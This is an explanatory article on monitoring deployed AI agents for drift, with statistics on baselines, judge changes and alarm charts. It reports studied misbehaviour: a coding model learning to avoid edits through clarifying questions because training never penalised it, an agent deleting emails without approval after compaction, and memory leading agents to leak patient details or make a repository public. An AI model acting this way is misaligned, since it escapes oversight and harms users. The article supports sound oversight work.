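# Monitoring deployed AI agents over time: drift, anomalies and changes between agents and their users

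## What it means to monitor an agent over time

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. When someone asks it to fix a bug, for example, it reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose the next step, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Companies run such agents for months, and an agent's behavior can change in that time because the company replaces the model, a tool the agent relies on is updated, or users bring it different work. Monitoring an agent over time means recording what it does in ordinary use and checking that record for changes.

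An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The model only takes in text and produces text, so the harness has to pass it the user's request, run the commands it asks for and feed back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* defines the harness more broadly, as the "full contract around the model", which includes the instructions. The broader definition is better for monitoring because an edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before every request), the agent's memory or a default setting can change what the agent does even when the model stays the same.

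An episode is one complete piece of an agent's work, from the user's request to the end of the task, including every step and every tool call (a request from the model to other software). The log of an episode is called a transcript, trace or trajectory. The log can differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, but the real outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An episode stream is the series of episodes from one agent, or from many copies of it, in order of time.

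Suppose a coding agent has 200 users who together start 1,000 episodes a day, and users undo the agent's work in 2% of episodes. That is about 20 undone episodes a day across all users, or one about every ten days for a typical user, who runs five episodes a day.

The agent is made up, but real companies keep similar counts. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, measures a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message to judge whether they were satisfied. They probably were if they move on to the next feature, and probably weren't if they paste in an error report.

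### Why a test before release is not enough

Developers test agents before release because they can repeat a test exactly, run it on every new version and see failures before any user does. Anthropic recommends keeping a suite of tasks that the agent should pass nearly every time, so that a drop in the score points to something broken. But each run of the suite only measures how one version handled one set of tasks on that day. To learn whether the agent's behaviour stays the same afterwards, developers need data from that later period.

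The version of an agent that passed testing may not be in use for long. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version is tested first, but at one point Composer still learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the training scheme never penalised it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with revealing the problem, and they then changed the training reward. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, so someone reading any single episode might well have seen nothing wrong.

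An agent's measured performance can also change when its owner has no record of changing anything. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about a fortnight apart. The firm released three updates that affected Zara's behaviour during those months, but the largest single jump in the scores, an improvement, came in late May, about seven weeks after the previous update. Zhang and Esposito offer three possible explanations and can't choose between them. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the model's vendor may have altered the model without renaming it, or the interviews may have been different, since software jobs made up 17% of them in March and 27%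 in May.

Zhang and Esposito use the speed of this unexplained movement to estimate how long an evaluation of Zara stays useful. After about five weeks with no new evaluation or release, the firm could no longer tell whether Zara had changed as much as it did around its most consequential update. This figure is rough, because the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks and most of the movement came in a few steps rather than steadily, and it covers only one agent at one firm. Still, five weeks is probably much shorter than the time many companies leave an agent running between thorough evaluations.

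*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists ways in which a system's users and surroundings change after release: the data it receives shift, people adapt their behaviour to its outputs, and they find uses for it that nobody planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related problem, the "evaluation gap", in which scores on standard tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. One of its examples is a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The evaluation gap differs from change after release because it exists on the first day of use, even if the agent never changes. Monitoring can reveal both, but a company that finds poor performance in month three needs to know whether performance was already poor in week one.

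Monitoring supplements testing but doesn't replace it. It is reactive, as Anthropic concedes, because users encounter problems before the company does. Its signals are also noisy, and live episodes rarely come with a correct answer to grade against.

### Scores, baselines and alarms

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the move from testing to monitoring as a change of question, from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" To answer the second question by calculation, one has to reduce each episode to a number. Xie writes the record of interaction t as X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t), where P_t is the prompt with its context, R_t is the response and U_t is any feedback from the user or the tools. The monitored score S_t is a number computed from that record and, if needed, the history before it. For the invented coding agent, S_t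 could be 1 if the user undid the work in episode t and 0 if not. One can also compute a daily score, such as the share of that day's episodes that users undid.

A score leaves out nearly everything in an episode, and a change in what it leaves out will go unnoticed. This happened with a version of Zara that the firm was testing before release. Zhang and Esposito report that in the summer of 2026, the reviewers' overall impression of it fell from 8.5 to 3.9 on a ten-point scale, while its scores on the nine-part technical checklist barely moved. The checklist had no item for whatever the reviewers disliked, so a firm that monitored only the checklist would have missed the decline.

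The baseline is the record of past behaviour with which the operator compares new behaviour. For the coding agent, it might be two months of daily undo counts. The operator has to decide whether to keep the baseline period fixed or move it forward over time, and which behaviour to include. Heule and Katz compute a separate baseline for each tool and each model, because different models get tool calls wrong at different rates. With one common baseline, a shift of users from one model to another could look like a fault in the tools.

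Even an agent that never changes will not produce exactly 20 undone episodes every day. The standard deviation measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its average. For the coding agent it is about 4.4 undone episodes a day, if episodes are independent of one another, so roughly two days in three will have between 16 and 24. (Real episodes are not quite independent. One user having a bad afternoon may undo five in a row, and then the daily count varies more than this.)

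An alarm is a signal that the scores have departed from the baseline by more than a set amount. In Xie's notation, the operator computes a statistic W_t from all the scores so far, and the alarm goes off at the first t for which W_t is greater than a threshold b. Alarms are judged by how often they are false, meaning that nothing relevant has changed, and by the detection delay, which is the time between a real change and the alarm. Suppose the operator of the coding agent raises an alarm on any day with 34 or more undone episodes. If the true rate stays at 2%, there will be a false alarm about once every 400 days. If the true rate rises to 3%, the alarm will take about four days on average. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but the delay longer.

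The word "relevant" in that definition is hard to apply, because scores can change when the agent hasn't, or stay the same when it has. In May, a second reviewer joined the Zara project and began scoring about half of each batch. On the same batches, this reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations below the first reviewer's. The raw average was flat over the whole period, but after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had done the scoring, it rose by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. The second reviewer's stricter scoring had hidden an improvement in the agent's performance. The same thing could happen when a language model does the scoring, if someone updates that model halfway through.

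### Three questions that need different data

Monitoring an agent can mean trying to answer any of three questions, and answering one usually doesn't answer the others.

One question in monitoring is whether a particular episode is unusual. For example, a coding agent asked to rename a function might delete a directory, or it might make 400 tool calls on a kind of task that normally takes 20. An episode that is improbable under the baseline is an anomaly. It may be a serious failure, or the user may have brought an odd task. An agent that runs 1,000 episodes a day will produce some anomalies even if it hasn't changed.

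Another question is whether the stream of episodes has changed. Suppose the undo rate rises from 2% to 3%, so that users undo about 30 episodes a day instead of 20. One such day is weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged agent would have a day that bad about every seven weeks. But a week at that rate would total 210 undone episodes where the baseline predicts 140, an excess of six standard deviations. A search for strange episodes could miss this change completely, because none of the 210 may look strange on its own.

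The last question is whether one pair has changed, a pair being one user and one agent that work or talk together repeatedly. This is hard to detect because one pair produces so little data. A user of the coding agent has about 150 episodes in a month and undoes three of them. If the agent starts serving this user badly and the rate doubles to 4%, the expected number is six. But among 200 users whose rates haven't changed, about 16 will reach six or more in a given month by chance. The change would also be hard to see in the whole stream, since it adds only a tenth of an episode to the daily total of 20 undone episodes. Even if the rise were definite, we still wouldn't know which side of the pair had changed. The agent may have stored something misleading in its memory of this user, or the user may have come to trust it with harder work.

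### What practitioners find difficult

The broadest survey of the practical problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops from April and May 2025 and on 87 papers released up to June 2025. Rao, Keller and colleagues put attendance at over 250, although the figures they list for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes, and the staff did the same with excerpts from the papers. The report lists what people in the field say they find hard, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Because its sources end in mid-2025, it contains little evidence about agents that work for hours without supervision.

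Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure stays reliable, how people and the system interact, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. Most of the difficulties with change over time fall under the first category. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. They did not know how to detect when a model had gone stale. Correct answers to check live outputs against often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Long-term tracking also requires extra logging, and a slow decline takes a long time to show.

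Change between an agent and its users falls under human factors, where the complaint was that there is too little research on the feedback loop in which people adapt to a system while its makers adapt it to them. One participant asked how to document the ways using these systems changes users' behaviour. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. That seems plausible, though the participants in the three workshops were not a random sample.

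Participants asked how often to monitor, and whether to do it on a schedule or in response to particular events. The Zara study suggests doing both, with a regular batch of reviews and an extra one after every release. Others said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. Xie lists options including recalibration, an audit, human review, falling back to another system and suspending the feature. Each of these takes work or disrupts the service, and an operator who has to go through that for repeated false alarms will eventually stop responding.

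## What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change in how an agent behaves in comparable situations, relative to a stated baseline. "Lasting" rules out a single odd episode or an afternoon of problems with one user. "Comparable situations" rules out a change caused only by users asking for different things. The baseline has to be stated because an agent may have drifted since March but not since last week.

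Other writers use the word differently. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses it only for progressive degradation, which excludes sudden or harmless changes. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies it to the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt, sent repeatedly. Under the definition used here, that variation is noise because nothing has changed. Operators still have to measure it because two batches of answers from an unchanged agent will differ, and only a difference larger than that is evidence of drift.

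The definition covers changes that are good or bad, fast or slow, and from any cause. Suppose the example coding agent writes a note in its memory that one project's tests need a particular command, and from then on runs them correctly the first time. This counts as drift, even though it is an improvement. The definition includes useful learning because a monitored score usually changes before anyone knows whether the agent's new behavior is useful, and because the same mechanism also produces harmful changes.

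Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's private habits, then set them professional tasks where those habits were irrelevant. In the paper's example, the user's habit of skimming novels leads the agent to choose "quick" rather than "comprehensive" validation before it merges a large product catalogue. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of the critical settings moved to a worse value with such memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. These figures don't measure how common the problem is, because the researchers had a language model rework each of the 105 scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. They do show that remembering a preference that is useful in one setting can cause harm when the agent works in another.

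A new model version also counts as drift, even though it arrives all at once. Someone could object that the new version is a different agent. For users, though, it is the same product, and they want to know whether it will treat their requests as before. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a language-model system should answer and when it should pass a request to a person, includes a simple statistic for this:

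D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here g_old(x) is the type of outcome the old version chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or escalating, and g_new(x) is the new version's choice. The operator estimates D by running both versions on one fixed set of requests. If they choose different outcomes on 40 of 500 requests, D is 8%. *RADE* treats such requests as cases to inspect, not as failures, since the new outcome may be better. If two runs of the old version disagree on 30 of the 500, most of that 8% is probably noise between runs and not an effect of the update.

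### A harder mix of tasks

When users bring an agent harder work, its average results get worse even if it handles every kind of task exactly as before. This isn't drift. To separate the two, the operator sorts episodes into kinds. Let w_k be the share of episodes of kind k in the baseline and r_k the fraction of them that users undo, and let v_k and q_k be the same quantities in the later period. The change in the overall undo rate then splits exactly into two sums:

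change = Σ (v_k − w_k) · r_k + Σ v_k · (q_k − r_k)

The left-hand sum, the case-mix part, is how far the average would have moved if only the mix of tasks had changed. The right-hand sum, the behaviour part, is zero if the agent does as well as before on every kind of task.

Suppose 80% of the coding agent's episodes are routine, with 1% undone, and 20% are hard, with 6% undone. The overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If the mix shifts to 60% routine and 40% hard, the overall rate rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%. The change in case mix contributes (−0.2 × 1%) + (0.2 × 6%) = 1 percentage point, which is the whole increase. An alarm on the overall rate would soon go off, even though nothing in the agent needs fixing.

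The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of decomposition in 1955, and economists have long used a regression version to study wage gaps. It has a known weakness, which appears when the mix and the behaviour change together:

| Kind of task | Share before | Undone before | Share after | Undone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 1% | 60% | 2% |
| Hard | 20% | 6% | 40% | 4% |
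| All | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2.8% |

The formula above gives a case-mix part of +1.0 point and a behaviour part of −0.2, so the agent seems to have improved. But it is equally valid to weight the change in behaviour by the old shares and the change in shares by the new rates. Each part is then +0.4, and the agent seems to have got worse.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data on the death rates of men and women in intensive care. They made 139 subsets of one dataset and, in each, divided the difference in death rates into parts, in both directions. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign between directions in 27 subsets, but only two of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With a large pretrained model instead, 76 subsets had a reversal and 19 were significant.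 They recommend always reporting both directions. An operator with only a few kinds of task can also look at the rate for each kind. In the table, those rates show that the agent got worse at routine work and better at hard work, which a single overall number would hide.

The formula can also give a quick bound. The share of software jobs among Zara's interviews rose by ten percentage points, which is one possible reason for the unexplained jump in its scores. This rise can move the average score by only a tenth of the gap in average scores between software interviews and the rest, so it can't explain much of the jump unless that gap was very large.

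A split like this depends on how tasks are sorted into kinds. If the hard tasks become harder, the formula will count the result as a change in behaviour. If users bring a kind of task that was not in the baseline, there is no old rate to compare with. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which applies the same idea to predictive models, handles this by adding a third distribution, made up of inputs common to the old and new data. It compares old and new behaviour only on these common inputs, and attributes the remaining change to the shifts from the old inputs to the common ones and from the common ones to the new.

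The mix can mislead researchers as well as operators. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email agent with memory through 1,867 real messages from one Enron mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001. Its violations, such as leaking private information, piled up over time, which looked like harm from memory. But they also piled up for an agent with no memory. The company was approaching collapse, and the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive. (A cumulative count rises even at a constant rate, so the comparison with the memoryless agent is more informative than the rise itself.)

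### When the judge changes

When another language model, usually called a judge, scores the episodes, updating the judge can shift the scores, just as Zara's second reviewer did. Such a shift doesn't count as drift in the agent because it comes from a change in how the agent is measured.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, gives a way to tell whether the agent or the judge has changed. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of items, called anchors. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of these items, and the operator tracks the gap between its score and the human one. Because the items never change, the agent cannot affect that gap, so a change in the gap means the judge has changed. Li's rule attributes drift to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm or within a set number of observations after it. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini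 with another as judge, the rule identified a judge change in 60 of 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, which also distorted the main scores, the rule identified a judge change in 110 of 120 runs.

The anchors must appear often enough to reveal a new judge before the altered scores set off the main alarm. The method also doesn't look for agent drift that happens at the same time as a judge change, because a judge alarm means the main scores can't be trusted. It probably misses judge changes that affect only kinds of answers the anchors don't include.

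The remedy for a changed judge depends on how it changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations but kept the proposals in roughly the same order, and an operator can correct such a shift by recalibrating. If a new judge puts the items in a different order, no formula applied to the old scores will recover the new ones, so an operator monitoring drift has to rescore the baseline episodes with the new judge.

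The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse than either, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so an operator who read a few would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge at all, and estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to find out which kind of change has happened. The fault did not extend to code review, where the same Mistral version could still tell good from bad.

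A newer judge isn't reliably stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of several models as essay graders and found that agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models. An operator can avoid some of these shifts by keeping one judge version for as long as its vendor offers it.

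### Drift within one long episode

An agent can also change during a single episode, which may last for hours. The model works from a context, the text of the episode so far, which is limited to a certain number of tokens (pieces of words). As the context fills up, the original instructions become a smaller part of it.

A model's drift from its instructions can stay around a stable level during a conversation, despite the common worry that errors compound with each turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested this on three fairly small open models in conversations of about eight to ten turns. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a fixed reference. The difference fluctuated around a level that varied by model and did not keep growing. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered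 that level. For the smallest Llama model, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium with a restoring force, because an unusually high value tended to be followed by a lower one. But any noisy measurement behaves that way, even if it is slowly trending upward. Ten turns are too few to rule out slow growth. Also, in the more realistic of their two tests, the models played customers rather than agents.

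Longer runs give a similar result for stronger models, except that some can continue the drift of a weaker model they replace. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. In a further test, the other models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the test. The exact ranking matters little now, because all of these models date from 2025 or earlier and the effect was quite different in a hospital triage simulation. But the result suggests that an operator who switches models in the middle of an episode may pass on the earlier model's mistakes.

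The best evidence of change within an episode concerns compaction. When the context is nearly full, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far and then continues from the summary alone. The agent loses anything the summary omits unless it can find it elsewhere. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user restated the instruction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

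Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations, and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Most of the summarising models were small open ones, and the inserted instructions often had nothing to do with the surrounding text. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of users' constraints. The summaries dropped 6% of the constraints on what to build, but 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

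In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a command-line program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. Some of that increase may be a mix effect, because the late summaries may come mostly from the GPT models, which compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule. Salle and colleagues found no sign that losing the rules caused cheating, since the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction. The inbox experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that compaction changes what an agent does.

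The task scores of the two models with the largest contexts barely depended on how early compaction happened, which is the more worrying result for monitoring. These models could lose rules while their success rates stayed the same, so an operator who tracks only success would miss the loss. The operator also needs a separate score for whether the agent followed its instructions.

An agent that loses rules after compaction as often in June as in January has a constant weakness and hasn't drifted between episodes. But if users start to bring longer tasks, more episodes will include a compaction and the agent's average performance will get worse, so episode length should be one of the variables that define the case mix.

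### Drift from one episode to the next

An agent can drift across episodes only if something persists after an episode ends, such as a new model version, an edited prompt or a growing memory. Memory is the hardest of these to monitor because it changes a little with every episode and release notes don't record the changes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort stored facts, and how an agent can keep using a clumsy workaround for a simple task.

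To separate the effect of memory from that of changing emails, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved a copy of an office agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They gave the agent the same 40 test requests with each copy, without letting it store anything from the test, and ran each request again with no memory at all. They counted a violation only if the agent committed it with memory but not without, and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory. This comes close to a literal test of the definition of drift, since the requests are identical and only the accumulated past differs.

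The rate of such violations generally rose as harmless records accumulated. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar, it reached 30% to 50% for memory systems that search widely through old material, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a system that keeps only recent items. In some failures, the agent answered a patient's question with details from another patient's file. The trend mostly held when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused problems in a pilot run. A random set of requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

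### Measuring the distance from a baseline

Undo rates and violation rates require someone to judge the result. Operators can also measure changes in behaviour without judging whether they are good. Common methods compare what an agent writes, which tools it uses, or the order in which it uses them.

To compare texts, the operator turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for lists a and b is

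cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The operator collects answers to the same requests from the baseline period and from now, and averages the similarity between old and new answers. This average is meaningful only when compared with the average similarity among the old answers. Embeddings can miss small changes with large consequences, because "the refund is approved" and "the refund is not approved" share most of their words and their topic. A harmless change, such as answering in bullet points, may lower the similarity a good deal. If someone updates the embedding model, the old and new scores are no longer comparable, as is also the case with a model used as a judge.

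To compare tool use, the operator counts how often the agent calls each tool and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new proportions p and the baseline proportions b:

KL = Σ p_i · log₂(p_i / b_i)

Suppose 50% of the coding agent's calls used to read files, 30% edited them and 20% ran tests, and the proportions are now 50%, 40% and 10%. The share of calls that run tests has halved, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old proportions is only about 0.07 bits. To interpret that figure, the operator has to know how much it varies from week to week when nothing has changed. The divergence also becomes infinite if the agent uses a tool that never appears in the baseline. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each set of proportions with the average of the two, and it always lies between 0 and 1 bit.

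Tool-call frequencies don't show what the agent asks a tool to do. In one of Dabas and colleagues' tests with real tool definitions, irrelevant memories led the agent to make a GitLab code repository public instead of private, but it called the same tool the same number of times. Frequencies also depend on the mix of tasks, since a week of documentation work involves fewer test runs than a week of bug fixes.

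Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, compares two sequences of actions by the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. If an agent used to read, edit, test and commit, and now skips the test, the distance is 1. If it instead reads two extra files and then edits, tests and commits, the distance is 2. Edit distance reveals changes of order that frequencies miss, but it gives every step the same importance, so skipping the tests counts as a smaller change than reading two more files. There are also often several good ways to do a task, so a large distance may be harmless.

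In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose a newer measure, based on the links between messages. They estimate what share of the uncertainty about the next message is removed by knowing the current one, when the message before it is already known. This share should fall if a response no longer affects what comes next, perhaps because the harness has dropped part of it. When they replaced responses with others from the same conversation, it fell by about 90%. But in 58 conversations between a person and a model, the estimate for the model's side was conclusive in only 25, and they haven't yet tested how quickly the measure would detect a real fault or how often it would raise a false alarm.

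### The Agent Stability Index

Since each measure misses something, it's natural to combine several. Rath's Agent Stability Index combines twelve, in four groups, for systems in which several agents work together.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers; edit distance between chains of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; parameter values |
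| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages per handover; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Rath rescales each measure so that 1 means perfect stability and 0 means none, then averages the measures within each group. The index is the weighted sum of these group averages. Rath computes it over a rolling window of 50 interactions and counts a system as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

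The list is a useful catalogue, and it includes parameter values, which many simpler schemes leave out. The way Rath combines the measures into an index is harder to defend. Rath doesn't derive the weights or explain how to rescale quantities with no upper limit, such as KL divergence. Averaging also hides failures. Rath calls human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but it makes up only a third of a group weighted 0.20, or less than 7% of the index. If people had to correct every interaction and every other measure were perfect, the index would still be 0.93. If any two of the twelve measures fell from 1 to 0 and the rest stayed at 1, it would still be at least 0.80. The coordination group, a quarter of the index, has no meaning for an agent that works alone.

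The baseline is the first 20 interactions of each workflow, which is very little data. If something goes wrong in 2% of interactions, about two in three baselines will contain no example of it. The interactions are also steps within one task, and the opening steps of a task differ from the later ones. An agent that first reads the material and then writes a report should change its use of tools halfway through, but this change would look like drift when measured against its first 20 steps.

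In Rath's 847 simulated workflows, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. People often repeat these figures, but they depend on what Rath built into the simulation and don't show how often or how fast real agents drift. Rath modelled agents with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and none of the data came from deployed agents. Readers can easily miss this, because the paper's abstract mentions simulation but its limitations section describes the data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services".

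Even as simulation results, the figures show less than they seem to. The median of 73 interactions is for the index falling below 0.85, while the index's own alarm rule requires it to be below 0.75 for three windows. A quarter of those detections came by interaction 52, when any window of 50 interactions still includes at least 18 of the 20 baseline interactions. The fall in success compares workflows with an index below 0.70 to others above 0.85, rather than the same workflows before and after drift. Rath also reports that the low-scoring group needed about three times as much human intervention, but the intervention rate is one of the twelve measures in the index, so some difference between the groups was built in.

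## When to raise an alarm, and how often it will be false

An alarm rule takes the scores recorded so far and gives one of two answers each day: raise the alarm, or wait. To see how such rules behave, suppose the operator knows the baseline exactly. For the coding agent, that baseline is an undo rate of 2%, or 20 undone episodes a day, with a standard deviation of 4.4. (In practice the operator has to estimate these numbers and keep them up to date, which brings errors of its own.)

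Xie treats the moment of the alarm, the first day on which the statistic W_t exceeds the threshold b, as a stopping time:

τ = min{ t ≥ 1 : W_t > b }

In probability theory, a stopping time is a moment you can recognise when it arrives, without knowing what comes later. "The first day with 34 or more undone episodes" is a stopping time, but "the worst day of the month" isn't, because on the 12th nobody knows whether the 20th will be worse. This matters when people judge a monitor after an incident, because they can easily look back at a graph and pick the day when the trouble "clearly" began, but no rule could have picked that day at the time.

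The average run length is the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when the agent has not changed, because any alarm is then false, and short when the agent has changed, because it is then the detection delay. Raising the alarm threshold b lengthens it in both cases, so a monitor's reported detection speed means little without its false-alarm rate.

### Shewhart, weighted-average and CUSUM charts

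The oldest rule comes from factory quality control. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm the first time an observation falls outside fixed limits (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). The limits are usually three standard deviations above and below the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, so the average run length (the mean number of observations until a false alarm) is 1/0.0027, or about 370. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away, and the rule takes about 44 observations on average to raise an alarm.

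False alarms on a Shewhart chart arrive at random, so the first may come well before the average of 370 observations. There is a 10% chance of one within the first 39 observations and a 50% chance within about 257.

A Shewhart chart is limited because it treats each day separately. Fifteen days in a row with 28 undone episodes would be almost impossible for an unchanged coding agent, but the alarm would never go off because 28 is below the threshold of 34. Two later kinds of chart combine evidence across days.

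The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, mixes each new score with the previous average:

A_t = λ·x_t + (1 − λ)·A_(t−1)

With λ = 0.2, today's score x_t has a weight of 20%, yesterday's has 16%, the previous day's has 12.8%, and so on. Because averaging smooths out noise, the limits can be much closer to the baseline. A common choice puts them about one standard deviation away once the chart has run for a while. For the coding agent, that means an alarm when the weighted average exceeds about 24.3 undone episodes.

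The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess. The operator first converts each day's count to z_t, its distance from the baseline in standard deviations, and then computes

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The alarm goes off when W_t exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is an allowance subtracted every day, so W_t tends to fall back towards zero while nothing has changed. The "max" keeps W_t from going below zero, so a good month can't hide a bad week that follows.

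Here is an invented week after the coding agent's undo rate has risen to 2.5%, with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Day | Undone episodes | z_t | W_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 27 | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 30 | 2.26 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.13 | 3.60 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.68 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 29 | 2.03 | 5.31 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off on day 7, although no single day's count comes close to 34. With these counts, the EWMA also passes its limit on day 7.

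Statisticians have long tabulated average run lengths for these charts. The figures below are from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, and assume independent, normally distributed scores:

| Shift in the average | Shewhart, three sigma | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
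| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, according to *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP. Many operators therefore run both. The choice between CUSUM and EWMA matters much less than the choice between CUSUM and Shewhart.

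These figures are for charts that look for changes in both directions. An operator who only worries about more undone work can use the upper limit alone, and then the false-alarm figures differ. For the coding agent, a rise from 2% to 2.5% moves the daily average from 20 to 25, or 1.13 standard deviations:

| | Upper Shewhart limit (34 or more) | Upper CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a false alarm at 2% | about 400 days | roughly 650 days |
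| Average delay if the rate rises to 2.5% | 21 days | 8 to 9 days |
| Average delay if it rises to 3% | 4 days | 3 to 4 days |

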